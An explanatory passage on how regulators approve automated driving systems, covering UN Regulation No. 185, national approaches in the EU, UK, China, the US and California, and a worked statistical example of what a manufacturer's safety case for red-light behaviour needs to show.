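According to UN News (2026), the safety management system must cover the car's whole life and undergo audits. The rules also provide for data recording, which *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes as part of a uniform international approach. The four main duties do not include explaining individual decisions. The rules are neutral about technology, so an end-to-end network can qualify if the manufacturer makes a good enough case for it.

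The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver is safer than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, and crash records alone can't show that a car meets this standard. Waymo notes that a crash rate for sober, attentive people is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they apply the standard and may choose among several approaches.

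The EU and the UK take part in the agreement behind Regulation No. 185. The regulation will take effect in every participating country that does not object or opt out (United Nations, 2026). The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard. China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. China's regulation will therefore probably require a safety case too.

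The US relies more on oversight after release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates possible defects, as in its inquiry into Tesla's red-light violations, and can order recalls. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked for views on the draft UN rules and how they might relate to future US action.

States can demand more. California requires permits, and its updated regulations, Sierra Daily News reports, add stricter criteria for a car's safety readiness, broader data reporting and standards for remote staff. Local emergency officials can also declare a temporary zone that automated cars must leave and may not enter. This gives officials some control over a car without requiring anyone to explain its network.

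### What a safety case needs to explain

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a safety case as a set of claims, arguments and evidence that an authority reviews. Waymo uses a safety case before releasing software, and does not treat its crash record as proof that a new version is safe enough.

Suppose a company claims that its car runs at most one red light in a million approaches. The claim rests on the same invented rates as before, one bad plan in 10,000 approaches and one miss by the validation layer in 100 bad plans. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 simulated approaches without a bad plan would support the first rate, and 300 bad plans, all blocked by the layer, would support the second.

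The company's claim also requires that the network and the layer fail independently, and neither test shows this. So a reviewer has to know where each gets its information about the traffic light, and test them together in conditions such as low sun.

The network could also have a weakness in a situation that is rare among the 30,000 approaches. Perhaps only 300 of them include a vehicle ahead that leaves on a turn arrow while the car's own light is red. Even if the network waits all 300 times, the upper limit on its failure rate in that situation is one in 100.

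The company can add more such scenes and use counterfactual tests to check whether it has reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere. If changing the light that applies to the car consistently changes the plan, while changing the arrow or removing the vehicle ahead does not, the network is probably responding to the right light. This partial explanation would support a specific step in the safety argument, and it might be more useful to the reviewer than an accurate account of every internal feature.

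The weakness of safety cases is that the company writes them and chooses which claims to make and which tests to include. A reviewer needs enough expertise and access to find what is missing. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, a proposal for a UN working group, warned that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. The group now exists, but according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29*, it has not finished its reference document and has asked for an extension until June 2027. Authorities may therefore have to review the first safety cases for learned driving systems without that guidance.
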